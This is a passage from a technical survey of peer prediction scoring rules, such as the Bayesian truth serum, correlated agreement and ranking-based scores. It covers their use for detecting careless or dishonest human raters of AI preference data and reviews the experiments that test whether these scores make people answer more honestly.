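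Prelec's article also includes a formula for finite groups of at least three people. It compares the rater with each other person in turn and leaves both out of the averages. To avoid shares of zero, it adds one imaginary vote for each answer. In the group of five, these extra votes also help the rarer answer. The expected information score per comparison there is +0.15 for B and −0.16 for A.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 paper, gives an example in which the original Bayesian truth serum rewards lying when there are only three raters. Applied to a preference pair, the example assumes everyone believes there is a 70% chance that 80% of people prefer the long answer and a 30% chance that only 10% do. A rater who prefers the long answer then expects a 76% chance that another rater agrees. If the other two raters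 are honest, this rater's expected total score is −0.45 for reporting the long answer and +0.30 for reporting the short one.

The imaginary votes cause this failure. Each comparison leaves only one real vote, so the long answer's share can only be one third or two thirds. Even if the remaining rater prefers the long answer, its share is 67%, below that rater's forecast of 76%. The long answer therefore looks less common than expected even when everyone prefers it. With a very large group and the same beliefs, answering honestly again has the higher expected score.

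Mytsyk and colleagues use groups of 64 responses sampled from the model. They treat each group as an approximation to a large group and do not claim a guarantee. With 64 human raters, an estimate of a true 40% share would still have a standard error of about six percentage points. Collecting 64 labels for every MultiPref comparison would take 16 times as many ratings as the dataset contains.

### Extreme forecasts and the weight on forecasting

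A forecast of 0% can make the scores infinite. If a rater forecasts 0% for B and anyone chooses B, that rater's prediction score is negative infinity. The same forecast makes the geometric mean of the forecasts for B zero, so everyone who chose B gets an infinite information score. Mytsyk and colleagues avoid this by moving forecasts slightly away from 0% and 100%.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose 40% of raters choose B. A rater who forecasts 0% loses 1.2 points if the company raises the forecast to 1%, and 2.1 points if it raises it to 0.1%. Either penalty is several times larger than the 0.29 points that B earned in the earlier example. A careful rater who is overconfident about other people's choices could therefore score lower overall than a random clicker with moderate forecasts, so a company looking for careless answers has reason to examine the information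 score separately.

The weight α matters because the formula compares a rater's answer with an average that includes the rater's own forecast. By forecasting a low share for the answer they chose, a rater can make that answer look more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that with α = 1, the loss in the prediction score exactly offsets this gain, so an honest forecast is best in a group of any size if the others are honest. This result covers only the forecast, and the guarantee that honest answers are best still requires a large group.

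With a weight below 1, raters gain by forecasting a slightly lower share for their own answer than they expect. The distortion is negligible in a large group but can be severe in a small one. With five raters and a weight of 0.2 or less, a rater could raise their expected total score without limit by forecasting closer and closer to 0% for the answer they chose.

### Different priors and different reasons

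More raters would not fix the theorem's assumptions about beliefs. The first is that all raters share a prior.

Raters in MultiPref who have the same preference probably don't all expect the same share of other people to agree with them. Jha found that, on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other, the experts and crowd workers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Experts who know that crowd workers often overlook technical errors would expect less agreement than a crowd worker with the same preference would. The forecasting question also has to specify whom the forecast is about, since a good forecast for the general public could be a poor one for a group of programmers.

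The theorem also assumes that raters with the same opinion make the same forecast. *Peer Truth Serum*, the 2017 paper that introduced a rule using only answers, rejects this assumption and says there is no known scenario in which it is reasonable. For example, two raters might both like the 53-word answer about the gold and silver necklaces but make different forecasts. One thinks hardly anyone would read 356 words about a gift and forecasts that 70% will choose the short answer. The other personally dislikes long lists but knows that most people like detail, and so forecasts 30%.

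The second rater may have a reason to lie. Suppose this rater also believes that people overestimate how many prefer short answers, and so expects an average forecast of 35%. Choosing the short answer would then score ln(0.30/0.35) = −0.15, and choosing the long one ln(0.70/0.65) = +0.07. Under a common prior, a rater who likes the short answer would always expect others to underestimate its popularity, but this no longer follows once raters have different reasons for the same preference.

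Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of behavioral research in which people interpreted identical questions in different ways. One rater may choose the answer they would want themselves, and another the answer they think would suit a typical user. Their choices can match even though they are answering different questions, and each choice is then weak evidence of how the other rater thinks.

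Asking people to predict others' answers also takes more mental effort and makes the payment rule less transparent, as *Eliciting health beliefs* notes. For a choice between two answers, people only need to give one extra percentage. On MultiPref's five-point scale, a full forecast would require five percentages that add up to 100 for every pair. Experiments would need to test whether people understand the rule well enough to respond to it.

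### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more, provided there are only two possible answers. It still requires a common prior. The rule, which they call the robust Bayesian truth serum, uses two other raters to score each person:

1. Take the first other rater's forecast for the long answer. If the person being scored chose the long answer, move the forecast up. If they chose the short one, move it down by the same amount. The size of the move is the distance from the forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.
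2. Compare the adjusted forecast with the second other rater's actual choice, using a scoring rule. If y is the forecast for the long answer, the score is 2y − y² if the second rater chose the long answer and 1 − y² if not.
3. Score the person's own forecast against the same choice with the same formula, and add the two scores.

Suppose the person being scored in the three-person example prefers the long answer, and the first other rater prefers the short one. The first rater's forecast for the long answer is 34%. The rule moves this forecast up to 68% if the person being scored reports the long answer, and down to 0% if they report the short one. Knowing both opinions, the person being scored would put the chance that the second other rater prefers the long answer at 66%, so reporting the long answer brings the adjusted forecast close to what they believe. Averaged over all the possibilities,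 the score in the second step is 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a false one.

Each of the two scores lies between 0 and 1, so extreme forecasts cannot make the total infinite. However, the rule rewards coordination more than honesty. If all three raters choose the long answer without reading and forecast 100% for it, each gets the maximum total of 2, while an honest rater who prefers the long answer has an expected total of 1.61. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that each score depends on only two other people, which makes it much noisier than a score based on averages from a large group.

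*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Its rule pays nothing for an answer that differs from a peer's. If the answers match, it pays 1 divided by the share of raters the peer predicted would give that answer. A separate scoring rule rewards the rater's own prediction.

Their numerical example fits a task with the options "A is better", "about equal" and "B is better". A rater who thinks A is better believes there is a 30% chance that a peer will say the same, a 40% chance that the peer will say "about equal" and a 30% chance that the peer will choose B. Output agreement would reward this rater for saying "about equal". But a peer who thinks the answers are about equal forecasts 60% for that option, while one who prefers A forecasts only 30% for A. The expected payments are

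reporting "A is better": 0.3 / 0.3 = 1

reporting "about equal": 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

reporting "B is better": 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The rule works with as few as two raters, but it needs an assumption that Radanovic and Faltings call self-predicting, which is that a rater thinks a peer is more likely to give a particular answer when the rater holds that opinion than when the rater holds any other. It can fail if raters believe that others use the grades differently. Payments also have no upper limit, because they grow as the peer's forecast for the matched answer shrinks. A forecast of 1% pays 100.

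A rule that scores answers and forecasts separately needs an assumption like this. Radanovic and Faltings prove that with three or more possible answers, no such rule makes honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs that raters might share. They also prove that no rule that uses only the answers to a single question can do this, even when the self-predicting assumption holds.

*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) avoids the extra assumption with a rule that works for small groups and more than two answers. The rule penalizes differences between the forecasts of people who gave the same answer. This makes it risky to misreport an opinion, because an honest forecast would then differ from those of others who gave that answer. But the rule would also penalize the two raters who like the short necklace answer for different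 reasons, since their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart.

For yes-or-no questions, Baillon (2017) does not ask participants for a forecast. Instead, they trade an asset whose value is the share of participants who answer yes. Those who would answer yes have reason to expect a higher share, so they are willing to pay more, and their decision to buy or sell reveals their opinion. For preference data, however, a company would have to run a separate market for every pair.

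## Scores that need only the answers

A company also needs neither a known prior nor forecasts if it gives each rater many items. A rater's labels on other items show how often they use each label, and so how often they would match a peer by chance. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) expect practitioners to adopt such scores more readily than the truth serum, partly because people reason badly about probabilities.

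### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule of this kind for tasks with two possible labels. In its simplest version, the score for one item takes two steps:

1. Choose a peer who labeled the same item. Add 1 point if the two labels match.
2. Choose another item that the rater labeled and a different item that the peer labeled. Subtract 1 point if those two labels match.

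On average, the deduction equals the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa, so the average score per item equals kappa's numerator. Averaging the deduction over many other items makes the score less noisy without changing its expected value.

In the harm example, where 10% of answers are harmful, careful raters agree on 68% of shared items. Their labels on two different items match 61.5% of the time, so their expected score is 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065. The rater who always says "not harmful" matches a careful peer 74% of the time on both shared and different items, so that rater's expected score is 0, as is a coin flipper's.

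The rule also removes the incentive to conform, because each label counts once toward agreement and once toward the deduction. When a rater concludes that an answer is harmful, there is a 38% chance that a careful peer labels it "harmful" too, but the peer uses that label on only 26% of items. Reporting "harmful" has an expected value of 0.38 − 0.26 = +0.12, compared with 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12 for reporting "not harmful".

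Raters also gain nothing by coordinating on one label. If everyone says "not harmful", their labels match as often on different items as on shared ones, so each rater scores 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives raters higher scores, although one in which everybody reverses their labels gives the same scores. The result allows raters to differ in ability as long as each is right more than half the time. If there is also some chance, however small, that each item has one rater who reports honestly whatever the others do, careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium.

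If a share π of items is harmful, and the rater and the peer are right with probabilities p and q, the expected score is

2π(1 − π)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A careful rater whose peer clicks at random (q = 0.5) therefore expects a score of 0, the same as someone who reads nothing. Rare labels also lower the score; the careful raters would expect 0.18 if half the answers were harmful. A rater who reads a random half of the items and answers the rest without looking expects half the careful score, whatever answers they enter for the unread items.

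Payments under this rule must still be large to make effort worthwhile. If reading an answer costs a rater ten cents' worth of effort, each point must be worth at least $1.54. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each item's score so that nobody's pay is negative. A careful rater would then earn about $1.64 per item, while someone who reads nothing would earn $1.54.

### Labels that go together

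With more than two labels, rewarding exact matches can backfire. Suppose raters grade harm as none, mild or severe, and careful raters often disagree about whether harm is mild or severe. The table shows invented data for two careful raters. Each entry is how often they give that pair of labels when rating the same answer, minus how often they give it when rating two unrelated answers, in percentage points.

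| | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +13.8 | −6.2 | −7.5 |
| Mild | −6.2 | +2.8 | +3.5 |
| Severe | −7.5 | +3.5 | +4.0 |

Under a rule that rewards exact matches, honest raters have an expected score of 0.206, the sum of the diagonal. If both raters instead write "severe" whenever they see any harm, they drop a distinction that the company asked for, but this adds the two entries of 3.5 points and raises their expected score to 0.275.

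Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced, removes this gain. It counts two labels as agreeing if the combination is more common on the same item than on different items. In the example, "mild" and "severe" count as agreeing, both when the rule adds points and when it deducts them. Honest raters then have an expected score of 0.275, the sum of all the positive entries in the table. No relabeling can beat that, because each combination counts as 0 or 1, so the highest possible score includes every positive entry and no negative ones.

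Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. No strategy scores higher than honesty, and labeling without reading always scores lower, but other strategies that involve reading may tie with honesty. In the example, the rows for "mild" and "severe" have the same pattern of signs, so a rater gets the same score for either label, and we cannot tell from the score whether they tried to distinguish the two. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that a rater whose peer is honest cannot produce such ties if no two rows and no two columns of the table have the same pattern of signs. A five-point scale meets this condition if each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its immediate neighbors.

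Graded scales often need this correction. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. Rewarding exact matches is safe only if any two different grades appear together less often than they would by chance. That held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Graded preference scales are ordered in the same way.

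The company needs only the signs in the table, which it can estimate from the raters' own labels if there are enough items. Raters could try to influence the estimate, but they have little to gain, because no table of zeros and ones would give them a higher score than honest reports receive under the correct signs. Estimation error remains, but it shrinks as the number of items grows.

### The score as shared information

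Correlated agreement also measures how much information two raters' labels share. The standard measure is mutual information, which compares how often each combination of labels occurs with how often it would occur if the labels were unrelated:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

In the original two-label harm example, the mutual information is 0.013 between two careful raters and 0 between a careful rater and one who always says "not harmful". Correlated agreement uses the same comparison but sums differences instead of logarithms of ratios. For honest raters, it equals half the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0.065 here. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a family of such scores by Kong and Schoenebeck that works for any finite set of labels and any relation between them.

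This reading explains why raters gain nothing by misreporting. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, changing a signal without using new evidence can't add information about something else. A rater who merges labels, replaces some with guesses or reports the opposite of what they think is only processing their own signal, so none of these changes can raise the mutual information between their labels and a peer's.

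Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, points out that, by the same theorem, the information two raters share is only a lower bound on what either one's labels reveal about the item. On a task where half the answers are harmful and raters are right 80% of the time, one rater's label carries 0.19 units of information about the correct label, but two raters' labels share only 0.07 because the peer's mistakes hide part of a good rater's information.

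Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so a rater who reverses every label shares as much information with a peer as an honest rater does. Robertson compares a scoring table fixed in advance, as in correlated agreement, with one that the company refits to the reports it receives. In the harm example, a rater who alone reverses every label and is scored against a careful peer gets −0.065 with the fixed table and +0.065 with the refitted one. The company can therefore catch such a rater only if it decides beforehand which labels count as agreeing.

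### Why preference pairs are different

All of these rules assume that items are interchangeable. Before reading the items, a rater must be unable to tell them apart, and knowing the right answer to one must not help predict the right answer to another. This is plausible for harm labels on unrelated answers, and for preference pairs if each prompt has only two answers and the company shuffles their order for each rater. With such shuffled pairs, the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule subtracts 50% for everyone, so it ranks raters in the same order as plain agreement, as does kappa.

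The assumption fails when a prompt has several answers and raters compare them in pairs. If a is better than a′ and a′ is better than a″, then a is probably better than a″, so the pairs constrain one another. If all raters perceive the same ranking of three answers without error, someone who prefers a to a′ should expect a peer to prefer a″ to a′ two thirds of the time, not half. If the deduction uses those two choices, an honest rater's expected score for a shared pair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Listing the peer's pair in the opposite order would change that score to 2/3, so the score would depend on how the company happened to store the pairs.

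### A rule made for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use these links between pairs to score raters. Suppose a rater compares a with a′, one peer compares a third answer, a″, with a′, and another peer compares a″ with a. Each report is +1 if the person prefers the first answer named and −1 otherwise. If r is the rater's report, j is the report on a″ and a′, and k is the report on a″ and a, the rater receives

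r·j − r·k

The rule gives the rater 2 points if their report matches peer j's but not peer k's, and deducts 2 points if it matches k's but not j's. If the two peers' reports agree, the rater gets 0. A rater who prefers a to a′ has evidence that a is strong and a′ is weak, so they should expect a″ to do better against a′ than against a.

The expected payment is easy to derive when all three people see the same random order without error. If a is better than a′, the third answer is equally likely to fall above both, between them or below both.

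| Position of a″ | j (a″ against a′) | k (a″ against a) | Payment for honesty | Payment for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above both | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between them | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Below both | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A rater's expected payment is (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3 for answering honestly and −2/3 for lying. Flipping a coin gives the average of the two, which is 0. If each of the three people instead has an 80% chance of getting any given comparison right, the expected payment for honesty falls to 0.24.

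The rule detects circular rankings. In the middle row, the peers' reports put a above a″ and a″ above a′, so a rater who says that a′ beats a completes a circle. Chen, Feng and Yu show that, when peers are honest, the report with the highest expected payment is also the least likely to create such a circle. But the rule doesn't show who caused the circle. If three people judge one pair each and their choices form a circle, all three lose 2 points, including any who were honest. As with the truth serum, a company has to add up many payments before it can judge an individual.

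### Uniform dominance

The proof requires a property that Chen, Feng and Yu call uniform dominance. Whichever answer the rater prefers, the peer whose agreement adds points must be more likely to report that answer than the peer whose agreement subtracts points. In the example, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. When this property holds, honesty is an equilibrium. It also gives raters a higher expected score than any other equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, except the one in which they all reverse their choices, which gives the same score. If all raters answer without reading, each has an expected score of 0.

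Preferences have this property if they satisfy two conditions. First, before reading the answers, raters have no reason to favor any of them. Second, if most people prefer a to a′ and most prefer a′ to a″, the majority for a over a″ is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry formula meets the second condition because the score gap between a and a″ is the sum of the gaps between a and a′ and between a′ and a″.

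A milder form of consistency isn't enough. Chen, Feng and Yu give an example in which people correctly order neighboring answers 90% of the time but the best and worst only 60% of the time. An honest rater would then lose about 0.21 points per comparison on average. Something similar could happen if the best and worst answers were hard to compare because they were so different in kind, such as a poem and a table.

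They also prove that the payment rule is essentially unique. If a payment depends on three yes-or-no reports and makes honesty strictly best whenever uniform dominance holds, it can differ from this rule only by a positive multiplier and an added amount that depends on the peers' reports alone. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule fits this form, with the same peer's report on an unrelated item in place of k.

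### A test on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on an existing survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 respondents, all women aged 30 to 49 with similar regional backgrounds who had spent more than five minutes on the task. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, took the three comparisons from the rankings and calculated the payment. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

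With the real rankings, 76.3% of people had a positive average. When the researchers replaced everyone's choices with coin flips, about 50% did. A person who guessed while everyone else kept their real rankings also scored worse than with their own ranking. The result did not depend on choosing a uniform group, since 78.5% of all 5,000 respondents had a positive average.

The other 24% matter more to someone looking for bad raters, because they received zero or negative payments even though they had presumably ranked the sushi by their own taste. Luck explains some of these results. The average payment was only 0.137, and with 100 draws, about one in six people with that expected payment would get zero or less by chance. Differences in taste probably explain much of the rest. Chen, Feng and Yu say that the assumption of similar raters may fail when preferences are highly polarized.

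### When plain agreement on rankings is safe

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which contains the earlier result on pairwise comparisons, also extends plain agreement to rankings of several answers. The score is the number of pairs of answers that two people put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. It is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. For three answers, identical rankings score 3, exact opposites score −3, and a random ranking averages 0.

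As with single pairs, the guarantee of honesty requires that no answer is a favorite in advance. It also requires that a rater's impressions tend to point the right way. The paper defines this to mean that if a set of impressions puts two answers in their true order, swapping the impressions of those two must produce a less likely set. Common ranking models meet this condition, and raters may differ in accuracy.

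The condition can fail when impressions occasionally contain huge errors. In one example from the paper, two answers have true values of 0 and 2, where lower is better. A rater who perceives them as −5 and −4 has the right order, but under the paper's heavy-tailed error model the reverse perception, −4 and −5, is 13% more likely. A rater with such impressions might do better by reporting the opposite of what they see. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the condition fails, there is a case in which no fixed score that rewards agreement with a peer makes honesty an equilibrium.

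Raters could still agree to submit one fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen. The paper's remedy is to shuffle the answers separately for each rater, as with pairs, and to rephrase them. Rephrasing could change the quality raters are supposed to judge, and it would not necessarily stop a group from ranking answers by length.

### Scores that work with a cutoff

The guarantees for the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule and correlated agreement concern average scores. But a company may pay a bonus to raters who score above a cutoff or dismiss those who score below one. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rule can reward honesty on average and still make dishonesty safer.

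Suppose two people in the harm example label the same two items, and correlated agreement uses each item once for agreement and once for the deduction. A careful rater paired with another careful rater scores +1 with probability 11.6%, −1 with probability 5.1% and 0 otherwise, which gives the same average as before, 0.065. Someone who always says "not harmful" always scores 0. If a company dismissed everyone with a negative score, it would lose about one careful rater in twenty and keep everyone who always says "not harmful".

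Stochastic dominance rules this out. It means that, when the peers are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely to reach any score cutoff as one who misreports. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers higher scores, whether they are paid by the point, want a bonus or only want to keep the job.

Any bounded score that rewards honesty on average can be turned into one with this property. The company converts the score into a probability and holds a lottery for a single point, so a higher average score means a better chance of winning. But a single lottery wastes most of the data. For output agreement over 100 items, it cuts the difference between careful and careless work, relative to the random variation in scores, by a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the loss by splitting the items into groups and holding a lottery for each. For correlated agreement,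 this still leaves the difference, relative to the random variation, half as large as it is without lotteries.

They also propose a rule called enforced agreement for tasks with two labels. The company decides in advance how many times each label should appear, changes any surplus labels at random and then applies output agreement. Suppose the target for 100 items is 74 "not harmful" and 26 "harmful". If a rater wrote "not harmful" every time, the rule would change 26 of those labels, and the rater's expected agreement with a careful peer would drop from 74% to 61.5%. A careful rater who met the target would stay at 68%.

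Zhang and colleagues prove that enforced agreement has stochastic dominance if seeing a label makes a rater think a peer is more likely to see it too. In simulations based on a real dataset with two labels, enforced agreement separated effort from guessing better than the other stochastically dominant rules, unless the two labels were almost equally common. For a single shuffled preference pair, plain agreement already has stochastic dominance if each rater expects a peer to agree more often than not.

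A ranking is harder because its comparisons depend on each other, so a lie about one pair can change others. Chen and colleagues prove that the Kendall tau score still has stochastic dominance under their conditions. In the proof, they correct a false ranking by swapping two neighboring answers at a time. Each swap changes only one comparison, and peers are more likely to agree with the corrected version, so the chance of the score reaching any given cutoff never falls.

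In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, the scores for honest rankings followed this prediction. On the sushi data, real rankings generally scored higher than random ones, but not at every cutoff, so the preferences did not fit the theory exactly. Average scores also fell steadily as the researchers made more random swaps in one person's real ranking.

Chen and colleagues then compared the score with six alternatives, including enforced agreement, mutual information and the bonus-penalty rule from *Carrot and Stick*. They measured how much a simulated rater's expected score fell as the rater became less accurate, relative to the random variation in the score. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau score responded most strongly to lost accuracy. The simulations assumed that everyone sees a noisy version of one true order, an assumption that favors a score built on agreement.

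### What each rule asks of the assignment

The rules differ most in who has to judge what.

| Rule | What the company must arrange | What it assumes about the items |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta-Ghosh and correlated agreement | Two raters share an item, and each also labels a different one | Interchangeable and unrelated |
| Bonus-penalty rule | Two other people judge the two linked pairs | At least three answers per prompt, none a favorite in advance |
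| Kendall tau score | Another person judges the same pair, alone or as part of a ranking | None a favorite in advance, and everyone sees a noisy version of one order |

The bonus-penalty rule is the only one here that doesn't need two people to judge the same pair. With three answers to a prompt, a company can give each of the three pairs to a different rater and score all three. If it starts from an arbitrary list of comparisons, it may need up to six times as many comparisons to complete the links. The rule cannot score raters on a dataset with only two answers per prompt.

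Covering more pairs makes each score less informative. If all raters are right on 80% of comparisons and each comparison is scored only once, the bonus-penalty rule needs about four times as many comparisons per rater as plain agreement to separate a careful rater from a guesser equally well. The two peers often give the same report, which makes the payment zero.

The Kendall tau score needs raters to overlap, but they don't have to judge every answer. A company can give each rater a subset, as long as every pair in it has some chance of also going to the peer used for scoring. It should then score the rater against one randomly chosen peer. Adding up scores against peers who judged different pairs can break stochastic dominance. For example, if some peers are accurate and others are guessing, an honest ranking can be more likely than a false one to receive the lowest score.

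The score also works with less than a full ranking. In Community Alignment, raters chose the best of four answers. If two people judged the same four, each would score 3 points for matching choices and −1 for different ones, so random clicking would average 0. But those raters were choosing by personal taste, and the guarantee of honesty assumes everyone is trying to see the same order.

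## Experiments with people paid by these scores

The theorems describe raters who work out what their peers will report and then choose the answer with the best expected score. Few real people do this, so only experiments can show whether the scores are useful in practice. There are two claims to test: that the score ranks honest answers above false ones, and that paying people by the score makes them more honest. A company that pays by the score needs both to be true, but one that only wants to find bad raters in labels it already has needs just the first.

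### A questionnaire with invented names

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms on a list they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to know one of them was exaggerating, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 participants said whether they recognized each of 72 items from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences, and forecast how many others would claim to recognize it. The researchers told the truth serum group that a method published in *Science* rewards honest answers, and that the third with the highest scores would earn $25 each. They asked everyone else to be honest and gave $25 each to a random third of them. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

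A second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised that bonus to 25 cents and showed people their pay after each item. The truth serum group earned $1.50 per point of information score, and the others earned a flat 25 cents per item.

| Items people claimed to recognize | Real, first experiment | Invented, first experiment | Real, second experiment | Invented, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
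| Ordinary pay | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Ordinary pay and bonus for claims | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus for claims | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The bonus more than doubled the false claims under ordinary pay but hardly changed them under the truth serum. Without a bonus, the truth serum made less difference. In the first experiment, it prevented between one and two false claims per person, out of 24 possible. Preference raters seldom earn more for one answer than the other, so a company would probably see something closer to this smaller effect.

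Some of the gain seems to have come from people taking more care. In the first experiment, the truth serum groups spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, while the others spent 6 minutes 28 seconds on the same questions. But money did not correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group without a bonus still claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because it looks like "interjection".

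### How well the scores ranked the answers

The formula had no information about which items were invented. Even so, in the first experiment's truth serum group without a bonus, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.99 on average, while denying knowledge of it scored +0.34. Under ordinary pay, the averages were −0.70 and +0.21, so the score ranked honest answers higher even among people who had never heard of the scoring method.

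Among people who earned a bonus for claims and nothing for honesty, the truth serum scored false claims higher (+0.23) than denials (+0.08), because people made more false claims than the group had predicted. The truth serum can therefore reward dishonesty when it is more common than people expect.

Scores added up over many items also gave some information about individuals. In the second experiment's truth serum group without a bonus, people with higher totals claimed to know fewer invented items (correlation −0.60). Three people had totals between 4.1 and 6.9, while everyone else scored at least 9.4. One of the three claimed to know *The Deli*, a film that never reached American theaters, but not *The Big Lebowski*. Weaver and Prelec suggest that removing these three might improve the data.

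Invented items expose people who exaggerate, but they miss some people who skip the reading. Based on the average scores in the first experiment's truth serum group, flipping a coin for every item would have earned about −0.03 per item, while answering "don't recognize" every time would have earned about +0.17.

Results on graded answers are less reassuring. Lehmann describes a 2019 survey that asked energy experts to choose among ranges of future price changes. For Australian oil prices, the truth serum gave high scores to experts who expected a rise of 11% to 25% and to those who expected more than 50%, but a negative score to those who expected a rise in between. On a preference scale, raters who choose "slightly better" could likewise lose points while those who choose the grades on either side gain them.

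Forecasts allow a more direct check once the outcomes are known. Lehmann reports that Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) ranked the participants of past forecasting projects with five peer prediction scores, including correlated agreement. Combining only the forecasts of the top 10% slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. Lehmann objects to testing the scores on existing forecasts because the scores are meant to change behavior. But a company searching old labels for weak raters needs this kind of evidence, since those raters have already done the work.

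### The rule or the promise

Participants in the first recognition experiment saw no scores until they had finished, so they could not have learned anything from the formula. The promise that honesty pays must have changed their answers. Lehmann calls this promise the intimidation method and argues that most experiments on the truth serum have tested only the promise. If people believe it, it doesn't matter which formula the researchers use, or whether they use one at all. The promise is also not strictly true, because honest answers have the highest expected score only if others are honest and the theorem's assumptions hold.

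Weaver and Prelec removed the promise in a third experiment. They gave 27 people the same 60 items and showed them their pay after each one, but did not explain the pay or ask for honesty. These people claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% under ordinary pay and 13% under the truth serum in the second experiment. They made fewer false claims as they went on, and by the last quarter of the questionnaire their rate was the lowest of the three groups, although only the difference from ordinary pay was statistically significant.

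This is some of the best evidence that people respond to the scores themselves, but it is limited. The group was small, and the researchers compared it with people from an earlier experiment. They also took the payments from that experiment's final scores, so participants were learning from fixed payments. Under the real rule, each person's pay depends on what the others are doing at the time.

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* describes much larger tests. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to toss a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43% tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm from MIT would detect truth-telling and that the top third would earn 50 cents extra. They reported 47% tails, so the treatment removed more than half of the gap between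 the control group's reports and the 50% expected from honest ones.

However, the coin tosses provide little evidence about the formula, because the improvement probably came from the promise. The truth serum assumes that a person's own answer is evidence about other people's, but someone who tosses tails learns nothing about anyone else's coin. If 47% of reports are tails and everyone forecasts 50%, tails scores −0.06 and heads +0.06, so someone who tossed tails scores higher by lying.

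In a second test, about 3,000 people reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. This time Frank and colleagues showed one group the current score of each option as they answered, while another group had only the promise. Both groups reported more honestly than the control group. The group that saw the scores gave reports slightly closer to what fair dice would produce, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

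Promising to pay people by these scores can still reduce exaggeration. In their fourth experiment, Weaver and Prelec compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, and paid all 70 participants 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. The oath group claimed to know 52% of the invented items, and the truth serum group claimed to know 21%. But the oath group lost no money by exaggerating, while the truth serum group had been told that false answers would lose them money.

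The promise worked better in some experiments than in others. Weaver and Prelec also asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical, but the truth serum lowered hypothetical support to 47%. Lehmann reports that in a similar 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, support was 40% in binding votes and 81% in hypothetical ones, and the truth serum lowered hypothetical support only to 66%. Simply warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous worked as well as the truth serum.

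### A replication that found no clear effect

People under the truth serum usually expect to earn more and have to make forecasts as they answer, and either could change their answers. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to separate these causes. The paper is a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. Schoenegger had earlier found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of seven questions on subjects such as torture, free choice and modesty.

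The new study put the same questions to 706 people in Britain, who answered on seven-point scales. It divided them into four groups:

- 178 people received ordinary pay.
- 185 people could also earn a £1 bonus if a "quality score" put them in the top third.
- 173 people received ordinary pay but forecast others' answers alongside their own.
- 170 people made the same forecasts, read the truth serum's promise and could earn the £1 bonus.

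The truth serum group did not differ significantly from the group on ordinary pay on any of the seven questions, though on one the p-value was 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. It differed significantly from the bonus group on two questions and from the forecasting group on one. But the test used for these comparisons assumes that one group's answers contain no chance variation. When the researchers used tests that allow for chance variation in both groups, no significant differences remained.

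Schoenegger and Verheyen designed the study to detect effects about as large as the earlier ones, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also measured only whether answers changed, because the participants' true opinions of torture were unknown. Participants had no obvious reason to lie, so there may have been little dishonesty for the promise to remove. The truth serum group got both the formula and the promise, so the study could not separate their effects.

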